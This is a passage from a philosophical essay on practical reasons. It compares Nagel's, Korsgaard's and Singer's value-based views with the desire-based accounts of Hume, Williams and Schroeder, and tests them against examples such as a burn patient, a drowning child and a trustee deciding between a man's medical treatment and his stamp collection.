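This is the kind of evidence that Carlson's objection calls for, but it isn't conclusive. People have only ever introspected their own pain, so nobody can compare how a pain feels when it is theirs with how it feels when it isn't. An egoist might say that a pain's being ours does matter, and that we don't notice this because every pain we feel is ours. Still, someone with a bad burn seems to object to what the pain is like, and other people's pain is like that too.

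Even if Nagel is right that pain gives everyone a reason, he is less clear about the source of that reason. He says that the sufferer wants the pain to stop because it is bad, and that deciding to want this isn't what makes it bad. That is also Raz's order of explanation. Yet Nagel classes the reasons that pain gives among those that depend on interests or desires, and suggests, roughly, that satisfying *involuntary* desires has agent-neutral value. A philosopher who traces reasons to preferences could therefore agree that everyone has reason to help the burn patient, and add that his pain is bad because he can't help wanting it to stop. The pain argument works much better against egoism than against preference-based accounts in general.

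### Kilimanjaro and the limits of impersonal reasons

Nagel does not think that desires in general give everyone reasons. In *The View from Nowhere* he imagines a man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro. The man's desire can give him a good reason to climb it without giving other people a reason to help him. In the 1979 lectures Nagel makes the same point about someone who badly wants to play all the Beethoven piano sonatas by heart. He may have as much reason to practise as to get rid of a headache, but strangers have little or no reason to care whether he learns them.

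Nagel explains the difference by distinguishing two ways in which value can depend on desire:

- Agent-neutral: everyone has reason to promote its being the case that if a person desires *X*, that person gets *X*.
- Agent-relative: if a person desires *X*, then that person has reason to promote their getting *X*.

Roughly, Nagel applies the agent-neutral principle to involuntary desires, such as the desire to be rid of a pain, and the agent-relative principle to desires people choose to adopt. We can understand why the pianist has reason to practise, but his ambition would give us the same reason only if we adopted it ourselves. Nagel says he doesn't think marathon runners are irrational, though their values are alien to him and he hopes they will remain so.

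Others may still have a slight reason to help the pianist, because success would please him and failure would be painful. Having the freedom and means to lead one's own life also has agent-neutral value, an idea connected to Nagel's later work on when a state may legitimately coerce its citizens. But these reasons don't give everyone a reason to provide people with whatever they want. Nagel denies that satisfying preferences has agent-neutral value in itself.

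A strict utilitarian might conclude that the pianist has no reason to learn the sonatas if it doesn't matter impersonally whether he learns them. Nagel sees no reason to accept this except a wish to remove personal perspectives from ethics altogether, which he doesn't share.

The line is harder to locate. According to Korsgaard, Nagel came to think it depends on how far a person's authority to confer value extends. On this view, people have authority over the value of their own inner states and of the conditions that determine what their lives are like, but not over the value of things outside them. If Korsgaard wanted a statue of herself on campus after her death, her wanting it wouldn't make the campus better or give everyone a reason to put one up.

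### Duties not to harm

If the pianist gives up his ambition, as he can, he loses his reason to practise. Nagel thinks we also seem to have agent-relative reasons that we can't give up, because they come from other people's claims not to be maltreated. Philosophers call these reasons deontological.

In Nagel's example, you have crashed your car on a lonely winter road, and your passengers are badly injured. The only house nearby belongs to an old woman who is looking after her grandchild. She has a car but doesn't believe your story, and she locks herself in the bathroom. You could probably make her tell you where the keys are by twisting the child's arm outside the door. Most people feel that this is not an easy choice, though it would be if only outcomes mattered, because a twisted arm is a much smaller evil than leaving your friends without a doctor.

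The badness of the child's pain can't fully explain why you shouldn't twist his arm. It would give you just as much reason to stop someone else from twisting a child's arm, yet the reason not to do it yourself seems stronger. Nagel suggests that the difference lies in what you aim at. Someone who aims at a result must adjust what he does to make sure of it, so if the child didn't cry out, you would have to twist harder. When the child begs you to stop because it hurts, the pain he is complaining about is your reason to go on. If you had instead frightened him by pounding on the door, you would also have caused him distress, but without aiming at it.

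Nagel is unsure whether this justifies the restriction or only explains why we feel it. Seen from outside, twisting the child's arm brings about the better of two outcomes, even counting the harm to the child, but from your own standpoint you would be hurting a child on purpose. He thinks both standpoints belong to us and sees no natural way to settle the conflict, though he allows that restrictions of this kind can give way when enough is at stake.

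### Korsgaard on reasons that people share

Nagel often writes as if values that matter to everyone are there to be discovered, while all other values belong to individuals. Korsgaard thinks he has left out the possibility that reasons arise between people. On her view, one person's ends become reasons for others because they recognise that person's humanity. Pain is bad for everyone *because* it is bad for the sufferer, and it does not also have to be bad independently of the sufferer.

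This would give Korsgaard an answer to Carlson. The burn patient has to acknowledge his neighbour as a person, as he expects others to acknowledge him, but he doesn't have to show that his neighbour's pain is awful in some agent-neutral sense. Korsgaard admits, though, that her argument explains only what follows if he acknowledges his neighbour, not why he must. An egoist who refuses to do so is no easier to refute on her account than on Nagel's.

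Korsgaard also objects that Nagel never says why the man wants to climb Kilimanjaro. A climber might tell us about the views or the challenge of overcoming her fears, and someone who collects stamps or barbed wire could tell us what is interesting about it. Korsgaard doubts that these activities have a value that was in the universe all along, but she thinks other people can come to see the point of them. In her view, we should be willing to help people with their ends out of respect for them as people, without first deciding whether the ends are valuable. She doesn't think we must promote everybody's ambitions, but she thinks we have a reason to help when, for example, someone nearby needs it right away.

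Nagel could accept much of this. He already says that we can understand the pianist's reasons without adopting them, and Korsgaard grants that a person may see what is interesting about an end without coming to have it. They disagree about whether the climber's ambition itself, apart from her pleasure and her need for freedom and opportunity, gives a stranger some reason to help. Korsgaard's view fits our sense that it would be cold to refuse a climber directions to the trailhead just because we don't care about mountains. Nagel can explain that too, since her disappointment matters and giving directions takes almost no effort. His view has more trouble with an ambition whose success she will never know about, though many people will share his doubt that strangers have any reason to help in that case.

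Korsgaard's criticism of Nagel on duties not to harm is more serious. If the reason not to twist the child's arm were agent-relative, she argues, it would belong to you alone, and the child would have no more standing to complain than a stranger has when a climber skips a climb. Yet the child is obviously entitled to object. She also thinks such acts are wrong because they treat people in ways to which they couldn't possibly consent, and not simply because they aim at something bad. In a case she takes from Williams, a visitor, Jim, can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. If one captive steps forward, asks Jim to shoot him and forgives him in advance, this helps to justify the shooting, though Jim would still be aiming at his death.

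Nagel can answer the point about complaint. Suppose you have promised to feed a neighbour's cat. Your reason is agent-relative, because it refers to your own promise and a passer-by who made no promise doesn't have it. The neighbour can still complain if you forget. So a reason can refer to the person who has it and still be owed to someone else, and Nagel says that these restrictions depend on the claims of others. Korsgaard acknowledges that her real disagreement is with his account of where such reasons come from. Her position is stronger there, because Nagel's appeal to aiming at evil doesn't explain why the captive's consent matters so much.

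Nagel's view handles pain better than Korsgaard's. If a dog is hurt on an empty road, its pain seems to be a reason to help it whether or not the dog could ever share reasons with anyone. Korsgaard's general reply to realists is that belief in moral facts can't explain our confidence in our values, because the belief rests on that confidence. Nagel could agree that it does, since he doesn't use the badness of pain to explain why we think pain is bad. He would say that the burn patient should want his neighbour to have a painkiller because of what the neighbour is going through.

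### Tom's pain and Tom's stamps

Nagel's distinction between pain and projects divides the trustee's problem in two. Tom's pain gives the trustee, and anyone else who could help, the same reason to pay for treatment. That reason doesn't depend on Tom valuing the treatment or on the trustee being fond of him.

Tom's wish for the stamps gives him a reason to buy them but gives other people very little reason to help him get them. The reason they do have is that he would enjoy the stamps and would be disappointed not to get them. If he wanted the set completed only after his death, even that reason would mostly disappear. On Raz's view, thirty years of serious collecting would give the trustee a further reason to buy the stamps. On Nagel's view, those years may greatly strengthen Tom's reason without much affecting the reasons of strangers.

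Unlike a stranger, the trustee has agreed to manage Tom's money, and Nagel counts agreements among the sources of agent-relative reasons. Depending on what he agreed to, the trustee may have a reason to follow Tom's instructions that other people lack. He also has the reason everyone has to care about Tom's freedom to run his own life. Neither reason makes the stamps worth having, and if the question were only which purchase would do more good, Nagel's view would clearly favour the treatment. But if Tom refuses it, the trustee might have to lie to him or coerce him to relieve his pain, and on Nagel's account there seem to be special reasons against doing either, even for a good result.

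## Singer's move from preferences to objective reasons

Nagel first claimed that every reason is a reason for everyone, and later gave up part of that claim. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on animals and global poverty, moved in the other direction. For some thirty years he defended an ethics that starts from what people want and makes no appeal to moral facts. He now thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, and that pleasure and pain, not preferences, make outcomes good or bad. A philosopher could make either change without the other, so each needs its own argument.

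### The argument of *Practical Ethics*

Singer's *Practical Ethics* first came out in 1980, with revised editions in 1993 and 2011. In *About Ethics*, the opening chapter of the 1993 edition, he imagines someone who has gathered fruit and must decide whether to eat it all or share it. She has never thought about ethics. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before she thinks ethically, only her own interests bear on her choice. Her interests include anything she desires, unless it conflicts with her other desires.
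2. To think ethically is to judge from a universal standpoint, where it makes no difference that an interest is hers.
3. So everyone else's interests must count as much as her own.
4. So she should do whatever best furthers the interests of all those affected, on balance.

Singer supports his claim about the universal standpoint by citing the Golden Rule, Kant and the "impartial spectator" of the eighteenth-century British moralists. He also relies on R. M. Hare, his teacher at Oxford. Hare held that moral judgments are prescriptions, closer to commands than to statements of fact, and that anyone who makes one must be ready to apply it to every similar case. On this view, ethics can be universal without moral facts. Singer says in the 1993 edition that philosophers who deny such facts are "no doubt correct".

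Singer develops the claim that everyone's interests count equally into the principle of equal consideration of interests, on which we should give the same weight to like interests, whoever has them. This doesn't require equal treatment. Suppose a rescuer with two shots of morphine finds two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain with a gashed thigh. Singer would give both shots to the victim in agony, because even her second shot would relieve more pain than the other victim's first. Applying the principle can also widen the gap between people. If the rescuer can save either the leg of someone otherwise unhurt or the toe of someone who has already lost a leg, he should save the leg.

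A critic can object to the argument at several points. One is that the woman with the fruit may decline to think ethically at all. Singer says that Macbeth can't justify murdering Duncan by citing his own ambition, because self-interest alone doesn't count as an ethical justification. This classifies Macbeth's reason as non-ethical, but it doesn't show that he has a better reason to spare Duncan.

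Raz would object to the starting point. If the woman wants the fruit because it will nourish her, then she should recognise from a universal standpoint that food is good for other people too. The argument would then lead her to promote what is good for everyone, and their preferences would matter much less than Singer supposes.

The person who finds a fruit tree may instead hold that whoever finds a tree has a right to its fruit. She would say the same if somebody else had found it, so her principle is universal, but it doesn't tell her to maximise anything. Singer admits this. He calls utilitarianism a "first base" and asks anyone who wants to go beyond it to give good reasons. In the latest edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) adds that if she can say nothing for her principle except that she prefers it, her preference must be weighed against other people's. But she doesn't think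 of the right as something she prefers, because she thinks finders would have it even if she wished they didn't. Singer's treatment of her principle as a preference is natural if there are no moral facts for her to be right about, and much less natural if there are.

### The child in the pond

Singer's best-known argument predates *Practical Ethics* and doesn't use any of this theory. Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* while some nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. He imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He says he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy.

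The principle behind this judgment is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Singer also gives a weaker version, on which we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even this version would require people to give away money they now spend on looking well dressed. It makes no difference how far away the victims are. Nor does it matter that other people could help, just as a passer-by isn't excused because others are standing around the pond doing nothing.

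Neither version mentions what the passer-by wants. He ought to save the child even if he dislikes children or cares more about his clothes than about strangers. His wishes can count only as part of what he would sacrifice by helping, which here is trivial.

Singer's conclusion depends on the premise that it is bad for the child to drown. He assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and gives no argument: "Those who disagree need read no further." He notes that people may reach this view by different routes. Someone who follows Nagel will say that suffering is bad whoever feels it. A preference utilitarian will say that the child wants to breathe and go on living, and that it is bad for such wants to go unmet. On this second account the duty still rests on desires, but they are the child's rather than the passer-by's. So the drowning child is a strong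 case against the idea that a person's duties depend on his own wants, but it is compatible with a preference-based account of what is good.

The preference-based account is harder to defend if the child is a newborn. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of the third edition, says that a painless death frustrates no preference of a being that has no desires about its future. A newborn seems to have no such desires. If the baby in the pond is already unconscious and nobody would miss it, a preference utilitarian has little basis for saying that its death would be bad. A simpler explanation is that the baby would lose a life worth having.

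A philosopher who thinks reasons depend on desires could agree that the passer-by morally ought to save the child, yet deny that a thoroughly callous passer-by has any reason to. When Singer still rejected moral facts, he could condemn such a man and try to change his mind, but he could not easily say what the man had got wrong.

### Doubts in the third edition

Singer had earlier called the denial of moral facts "no doubt correct", but by 2011 he wrote only that it "may be correct". In the preface he says he has become "more ready to entertain – although not yet embrace" the idea of ethical truths that don't depend on anyone's desires. He credits this change to a draft of *On What Matters* by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit's best-known example on the subject is a person who has no wish to avoid future agony.

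In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit had already denied, as Raz does, that desires themselves provide reasons. He says the deepest disagreement is over what reasons we have for our desires. He thinks that desire-based theories can't recognise such reasons, and that these are among the most important practical reasons we have.

Singer's other doubt came from a problem inside his own theory. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reviewing the first edition, had asked why a preference utilitarian shouldn't let someone die as long as he creates a new person whose satisfied preferences make up for the loss. Singer answers that creating a preference and then satisfying it does no good in itself. If someone is thirsty, we have a reason to give her water, but no reason to make people thirsty so we can give them a drink. He suggests thinking of each new preference as a debit in a moral ledger, and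 of satisfying it as merely cancelling that debit.

This debit view of preferences explains why it is wrong to have a child who will live in misery for a year and then die, but not wrong to choose not to have a child who would be happy. Unfortunately, it also implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born, since nobody gets everything they want and every life therefore leaves some debit.

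Singer tests the debit view by comparing two universes. One never contains any sentient life. The other contains several billion people who love their friends and children, do fulfilling work, make discoveries and write music as good as Mozart's, but die with some of their desires unmet. On the debit view, the empty universe is better. Singer finds it obvious that the populated universe is better, and concludes that its value can't depend on preferences.

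Singer admits that a preference utilitarian could insist that the empty universe is no worse and attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to have children. In an online discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2011), a commentator on the chapter replied more bluntly that people who prefer empty universes merely have odd preferences. Singer said in the same discussion that the question of objective moral truth was too big to answer there, and referred readers to Parfit.

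The example is good evidence that satisfied preferences aren't the only thing that makes a world good. But it doesn't show that moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, because someone who agreed with Hare could also prescribe a world full of happy people over an empty one. It also left Singer with two kinds of value, one that depends on preferences and one that doesn't, and he acknowledged that he had no clear way to weigh them when they conflict. Looking back on his change of mind in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) calls the combination awkward and explains that his doubts began at about the time the publisher wanted the manuscript.

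### Sidgwick's axioms

Singer resolved the awkwardness in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which he wrote with the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. The book defends the approach of Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who wrote *The Methods of Ethics*. De Lazari-Radek and Singer explain that Sidgwick thought reasoning can take us to an objective standpoint detached from our own perspective. He called this standpoint "the point of view of the universe", and the book takes its title from him.

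Sidgwick based his ethics on principles that he thought anyone could see to be true by reflecting carefully on them. The *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*, which collects the book's chapter abstracts, gives three of these axioms:

- *Justice:* if I judge that an action is right for me, I imply that it is right for anyone similar in similar circumstances.
- *Prudence:* I should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later.
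- *Benevolence:* I am morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as my own, unless it is smaller when viewed impartially, or I am less able to know it or bring it about.

An egoist has to reject the axiom of benevolence but can accept the axioms of justice and prudence. This was a problem for the argument of *Practical Ethics*, in which Singer tried to derive equal concern for everyone from the requirement to judge like cases alike, which is hardly stronger than the axiom of justice. He and de Lazari-Radek later held that reason can recognise the axiom of benevolence directly, without deriving it from anything weaker. On this view, a callous passer-by at the pond is mistaken about what he has reason to do.

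This bold claim depends heavily on what counts as self-evident. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that Sidgwick thought it "certainly not" self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others whose happiness depends on us just as much. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that a strong feeling that something is right doesn't make it true, and that any special duty to our own children needs some other justification, which they can find in the good that parents do by looking after their own children. But as Crisp says, the warning about strong feelings applies equally to universal benevolence. Singer can consistently appeal to self-evidence, but that appeal won't persuade many parents.

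Singer agrees with Parfit only in part. In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, an interview with Walker, he says that there are objective truths, but he allows that without them things could still matter in a weaker sense, because they matter to a person or a group.

### Whether an egoist can decline

Sidgwick thought that egoism was as rational as benevolence. He called this the dualism of practical reason and feared it meant reason couldn't fully guide us when our own good conflicts with everyone else's.

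In *Practical Ethics* Singer could set egoism aside as not an ethical view. He gave up this option when he and de Lazari-Radek defined an ethically required action as one we have decisive reason to do. On that definition, egoism is a rival answer to the question of what ethics requires, and they have to show that it is wrong. Brad Hooker, in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, sees some plausibility in the idea that ethics never requires what we lack decisive reason to do. The converse, that ethics requires whatever we have decisive reason to do, is harder to believe. I may have decisive reason to take an umbrella, but it isn't unethical to leave it at home.

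In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue against egoism that evolution explains its appeal in a way that undermines it, but doesn't do the same for impartial benevolence. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, Crisp (2016) denies that egoism is any more vulnerable than benevolence. He also thinks W. D. Ross's theory, which has several basic principles of duty, remains a serious rival to utilitarianism.

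Crisp has since moved closer to Singer, partly for reasons unrelated to evolution. Suppose I must choose between two outcomes that differ only in that one contains more happiness. Crisp thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the happier one, since it can't be rational to waste value for nothing. Now suppose one outcome is better for me and worse for an innocent stranger, and the other is the reverse. The egoist says I should favour myself simply because I am the one who gains. Crisp finds identity a less secure basis for a reason than value. We would doubt the rationality of aliens who threw away happiness for no purpose more than that of aliens who gave no special weight to their own good.

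He adds that egoism needs a self that lasts through time, and that we may be no more than a series of connected experiences. He concedes that an egoist who accepted this could still say, "I should make my own series as good as possible."

Crisp's comparison makes egoism look less secure than it did to Sidgwick. But the principle Crisp finds undeniable is only that there is *some* reason to produce more happiness when everything else is equal. He allows that rights, desert or loyalty to family might outweigh that reason. Someone could accept the principle and still care far more about her own children than about strangers, which the axiom of benevolence, taken at face value, doesn't permit. The argument therefore supports the existence of reasons that don't depend on wants better than it supports Singer's view of how demanding they are.

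### Why pleasure and not preference

The axiom of benevolence requires us to promote everyone's good but does not define that good, so hedonism needs a separate argument. De Lazari-Radek persuaded Singer of hedonism while they were writing the book, and he links the change to his acceptance of objective ethics. This seems to be because he had derived preference utilitarianism from Hare's theory of moral judgment. When he gave up that theory, he lost his main reason for treating preferences as basic.

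That explains why he was free to leave preferences behind, but not why he settled on pleasure. In 2011 he had sketched a dispute between hedonists and preference utilitarians about people who badly want to win the lottery. He cited research which found that winners of big lotteries are not significantly happier than before once the excitement fades. A preference utilitarian can answer that only informed preferences count. The hedonist replies that if we would drop many of our preferences on learning that they wouldn't make us happy, happiness must be what we cared about all along. But the preference utilitarian can point to a poet who would choose a less happy life if it let her write great poems. Her choice is awkward for a hedonist because learning more about happiness wouldn't change her mind.

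Sidgwick argues that careful reflection will show that nothing is good for its own sake except desirable consciousness, which he took to be pleasure. Many people reflect and reach a different conclusion. Raz, who is as much an objectivist about reasons as Singer has become, thinks that people do well by succeeding in worthwhile goals. When Singer described the better universe, he included knowledge, friendship and beauty, and said that all of these might have value. A strict hedonist can't rule out that a universe of contented sheep would be better still, if it held a greater surplus of pleasure.

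The fundraiser whose hospital was never built is a hard case for the later Singer. If she never finds out, her life contains as much pleasure as it would have if the hospital had opened, so on his view it went just as well for her. He can reply that the sick children suffered the loss, because they got no treatment, and that much of our dismay is on their behalf. This is a good reply, but it seems less convincing if we imagine that another charity treated all the children anyway. She still wasted twenty years, and many people will think this was bad for *her*.

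Hedonism has one advantage over Singer's 2011 position, because with only one kind of value, there are no conflicts between kinds to settle. But a simple theory can still leave something out, and the step to hedonism is the weakest part of Singer's later view. Someone could reject hedonism and still accept everything he says about impartial reasons.

### Two verdicts on Tom

The early Singer would have the trustee start with what Tom wants. If Tom wants the stamps more than he wants relief from his pain, and nobody else is affected, buying the stamps is better. But if Singer counted only informed preferences, and Tom wrongly thought his illness was incurable, Tom might get the treatment after all.

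The later Singer holds that Tom's pain is bad whatever Tom says about it, and that the stamps matter only for the pleasure they would bring and the disappointment they would prevent. Tom's wish is useful evidence about both. On this view, the trustee should normally pay for the treatment, but not if forcing it on Tom would make him more miserable than the illness does.

At both stages Tom's good counts for no more than a stranger's, so the trustee might wonder whether the money would do more good as famine relief. Singer has always accepted that we may do better by following general rules than by calculating each time, and trusts would be little use if trustees gave the money away whenever they saw a better cause. The later Singer also agrees with Sidgwick that it can be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly. So he can't rule out in principle that the trustee should tell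 Tom the stamps were sold out and quietly pay the doctor.

The two verdicts differ most clearly if Tom knows everything about his illness, has thought it over calmly, and still prefers the stamps. The early Singer would tell the trustee to buy them, while the later Singer would say that Tom is wrong about what is good for him, provided the treatment would leave him with a better balance of pleasure over pain.

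## The case that reasons depend on what a person wants

The later Singer says that Tom is wrong to prefer the stamps, even when Tom is calm and well informed. A philosopher who thinks reasons depend on what a person wants will reply that if Tom simply cares more about the stamps, it is hard to see what his mistake could be.

This view owes most to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", by which he meant desires and emotions. A hiker can work out by reasoning that there is a stream over the next ridge, but this won't affect where she walks unless she wants water or something that water would help her get. Hume thought we use reason to find out what is true and how to get what we want, but that reason alone can't give us an aim. Philosophers now call a theory of reasons "Humean" if it explains all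 of a person's reasons by their desires, whether or not Hume would have accepted it.

### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams, the critic of utilitarianism whom Korsgaard credits with changing Nagel's mind, gave the best-known modern defence of this view in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He generally distrusted theories in ethics, but in *Interview with Bernard Williams*, which Man Without Qualities posted in 2015, he said he had a definite position on this subject and still defended it.

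Williams starts with two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the *internal* reading, the claim is true only if the action would serve some motive the person has. On the *external* reading, it can be true whatever their motives are.

The simplest internal theory is that people have reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires. Williams rejects it because desires can rest on false beliefs. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, so he wants to mix it with tonic and drink it. Williams says the man has no reason to drink it, though he thinks he does. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, if learning some fact would move him to act, given what he already cares about.

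Besides desires, Williams counts loyalties, emotional habits, long-term projects and dispositions to judge things good or bad among a person's motives, and none of these has to be selfish. He also thinks deliberation involves more than finding means to an end. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to decide what would make it entertaining, and someone whose aims conflict may have to decide which matters most to her or find an order in which she can pursue them all. People may also come to want something new, or stop wanting something, when they imagine what it would be like.

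Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story, whose family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his relatives say that he has a reason to enlist, they won't withdraw the claim on learning that nothing he cares about could lead him to do it, so they must mean it externally. Williams's argument that there are no such reasons goes roughly as follows:

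1. If something is a reason for a person to act, they could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what they do intentionally. An external reason would hold whatever Owen's motives were, so it can't by itself explain anything he does. His *believing* that he has such a reason might.
3. If Owen came to believe that family tradition was a reason to enlist, he would acquire a new motive. But he would have to acquire it by thinking about the matter correctly, and not because his family's speeches carried him away.
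4. So the claim that Owen has an external reason to enlist must imply that he would become motivated to enlist if he deliberated rationally, whatever motives he started with.
5. Deliberation has to start from some motive. If Owen could reach the new motive from those he already has, his reason was internal all along. If he couldn't, he has nothing to deliberate from.
6. So people have reason to do only what they could come to be motivated to do by sound deliberation from their existing motives.

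Someone might reply to the fifth step that every rational person is already motivated to do whatever they have reason to do. Owen would then enlist once he believed he had a reason to. Williams answers that this only postpones the problem, because it doesn't explain what Owen would be believing.

Williams can still call the callous man who walks past the drowning child cruel or selfish, and say that it would be better if the man were different. But he calls it "bluff" to suggest that such a man must also be irrational. As he puts it, "The trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality." He adds that we have reason to bring up children with a sense of fairness, because we have one ourselves. In *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, a qualified defence of Williams, Wilson (2016) argues that Williams's views on reasons are the key to his criticism of moral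 theories.

### Whether a reason must be able to motivate

Critics often say that Williams's first step confuses motivating reasons with normative ones. The drowning child's danger may justify a rescue even if it does not motivate the passer-by and so explains nothing he does.

Williams distinguishes the reasons that explain an action from the reasons a person has to act. He considers saying that a man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink it, since we would explain his drinking in the same way if the bottle did hold gin. He refuses because that would make reasons only a matter of explanation and ignore the man's rationality. The first step of his argument links the two kinds of reason without equating them, since it requires only that a person *could* act for any reason they have.

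Even this weaker link has exceptions. Suppose Tom loves surprises, and his friends have secretly arranged an exhibition of his collection at the town hall tonight. That seems to be a reason for him to go, but he couldn't go for that reason, because finding out would spoil the surprise. Tom's love of surprises may be what makes the exhibition a reason for him, so the example doesn't favour value over preference. It shows only that philosophers who base reasons on preferences would do better not to rest their whole case on the first step.

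Other critics accept that reasons must be able to motivate but deny that desires do the motivating. Tanyi (2006), in *An Essay on the Desire-Based Reasons Model*, argues that a desire must be present when someone acts, but that beliefs about its object, together with beliefs about what there is reason to do, motivate the person. Nagel's hiker, with her motivated desire to fill her bottle, is an example. Tanyi's argument may defeat a simpler argument from motivation, but it does little to weaken Williams's, because Williams grants that believing you have a reason may be enough to motivate you.

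The fourth step is easier to resist. Raz or Nagel could say that when Owen's relatives call family honour a reason to enlist, they mean that it counts in favour of enlisting, not that deliberation would lead Owen to enlist. Williams himself says that the relatives almost certainly don't mean that rational deliberation would lead him there. He uses this against philosophers who believe in external reasons, arguing that they would have to show that the same words mean something else when they are true. But it seems to count at least as much against his own account of what an external claim has to mean. If a reason is simply something that counts in favour of an action, the relatives speak falsely because family honour doesn't favour enlisting, and someone who tells the passer-by that he has a reason to save the child uses the word in the same sense and speaks truly.

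Raz and Nagel could also deny that people reach new motives only by reasoning from old ones. A person who sees that it is raining doesn't infer this from earlier beliefs, and someone who sits with a burn patient may likewise come to see that the patient's pain matters. Williams can accept many such cases, since he thinks there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion". The more of these cases he counts as rational thought, the less his verdicts differ from those of a value-based account, though they still differ over a person whom no amount of imagination would move.

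Raz and Nagel have a harder time explaining how seeing a reason differs from acquiring a conviction in some other way. If Owen came home from dinner convinced that honour required him to enlist, his family would say that he had finally seen the point. A value-based philosopher would say that he had been talked into a mistake, but she would have to rely on her own view of family honour to say so. Lillehammer raises a related worry about ends that give people reasons regardless of how anyone would respond to them. He compares such a reason to a joke that is funny though nobody could ever detect that it is. We can think that the passer-by has a reason to save the child without believing in reasons of that kind, since most people respond to it at once. But a philosopher who explains the reason by value alone must either accept that undetectable reasons could exist or explain why they couldn't.

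### Schroeder's theory

The American philosopher Mark Schroeder defends a Humean theory that does not depend on Williams's argument. He took the title of his book, *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), from Hume's remark, as Kadoya notes in the review *Mark Schroeder, Slaves of the Passions*. He begins with two men invited to the same party. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Since this is the only difference we know of between them, it seems that something in their psychology must explain why their reasons differ.

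Almost everyone can agree about Ronnie. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* points out that typical realists about value and their opponents both accept that some things are valuable only because particular people happen to value them. The contentious part of Schroeder's theory is its claim that all reasons, including a reason to help someone in need, have the same kind of explanation as Ronnie's.

In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010), Schroeder explains that Ronnie's reason is the fact that there will be dancing. Ronnie's desire is a background condition that makes this fact a reason for him, but it is not itself the reason or any part of it. Similarly, a ticket gets you into a theatre only if the show is on, but the show's being on is not a second ticket. This protects Schroeder from Raz's charge of double-counting, because he doesn't count the desire as another reason.

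Schroeder also denies that people have a basic reason to satisfy their desires, from which all their other reasons follow. A Humean would have to explain that basic reason by a desire too, and Schroeder thinks it would be incoherent to try. He says instead that having a reason simply consists in having a certain kind of psychology. McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder’s Hypotheticalism*, quotes his definition, which in slightly simpler words is:

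- *R* is a reason for *X* to do *A* if and only if *X* has a desire for some outcome *p*, and the truth of *R* is part of what explains why *X*'s doing *A* promotes *p*.

In Ronnie's case, *R* is the fact that there will be dancing at the party, *A* is going to it, and *p* is that Ronnie dances.

Parfit objects that definitions like this make practical reasoning trivial. If Ronnie's having a reason to go to the party just *is* the fact that going would promote one of his desires, he seems to learn nothing when he moves from "this would get me what I want" to "I have a reason to do it". Tanyi thinks this objection is not decisive as it stands. People learned something when they discovered that water is H₂O, even though being water just is being H₂O, and a Humean can hope that reasons will turn out to be similar. But Tanyi argues that such a reduction mustn't change our idea of a reason too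 much, and that desire-based theories do change it too much.

### Whether Ronnie's reason is his enjoyment

A value-based philosopher can explain the difference between Ronnie and Bradley in another way. Ronnie will enjoy the party and Bradley won't. Enjoyment is good, and people enjoy different things, so the same good gives them different reasons.

To test this, we need cases in which what a person wants differs from what he would enjoy. Suppose Ronnie still longs to dance, but a knee injury means he would now hate every minute of it. His reason to go seems much weaker, if he has one at all. Now suppose Bradley has only ever danced at school, where people laughed at him. He doesn't want to go tonight, but he would have a wonderful time if he did. He seems to have a reason to go anyway.

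Schroeder can explain both cases by appealing to other desires. Ronnie wants to avoid pain, and Bradley, like nearly everyone, wants to enjoy himself. On this account, the fact that Bradley would have a wonderful time is a reason for him to go because it explains why going would promote that wider desire. So the cases are evidence against the view that a desire for dancing is what matters, but they leave open whether Bradley's enjoyment gives him a reason because it is good or because he wants it.

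The appeal to enjoyment also depends on what enjoyment is. If it consists partly in liking an experience and wanting it to go on, a favourable attitude is again part of what makes the party worth going to. And some people want things they don't expect to enjoy. A woman may spend years finishing her late father's translation of a long poem and find the work tedious. A philosopher who bases reasons on value must point to some other good in it, such as loyalty or the worth of the poem, and then explain why this gives her a reason that her father's neighbours don't have.

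### Reasons for everyone

Schroeder thinks the Humean theory matters mainly because of its consequences for morality. Many people believe that if an act is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they are like. If all reasons depend on desires, this looks impossible. Schroeder describes three responses. J. L. Mackie concluded that nothing is really wrong. Gilbert Harman concluded that wrongness is relative to people who have the right reasons, and Philippa Foot that an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it. Williams's treatment of the callous man is close to Foot's.

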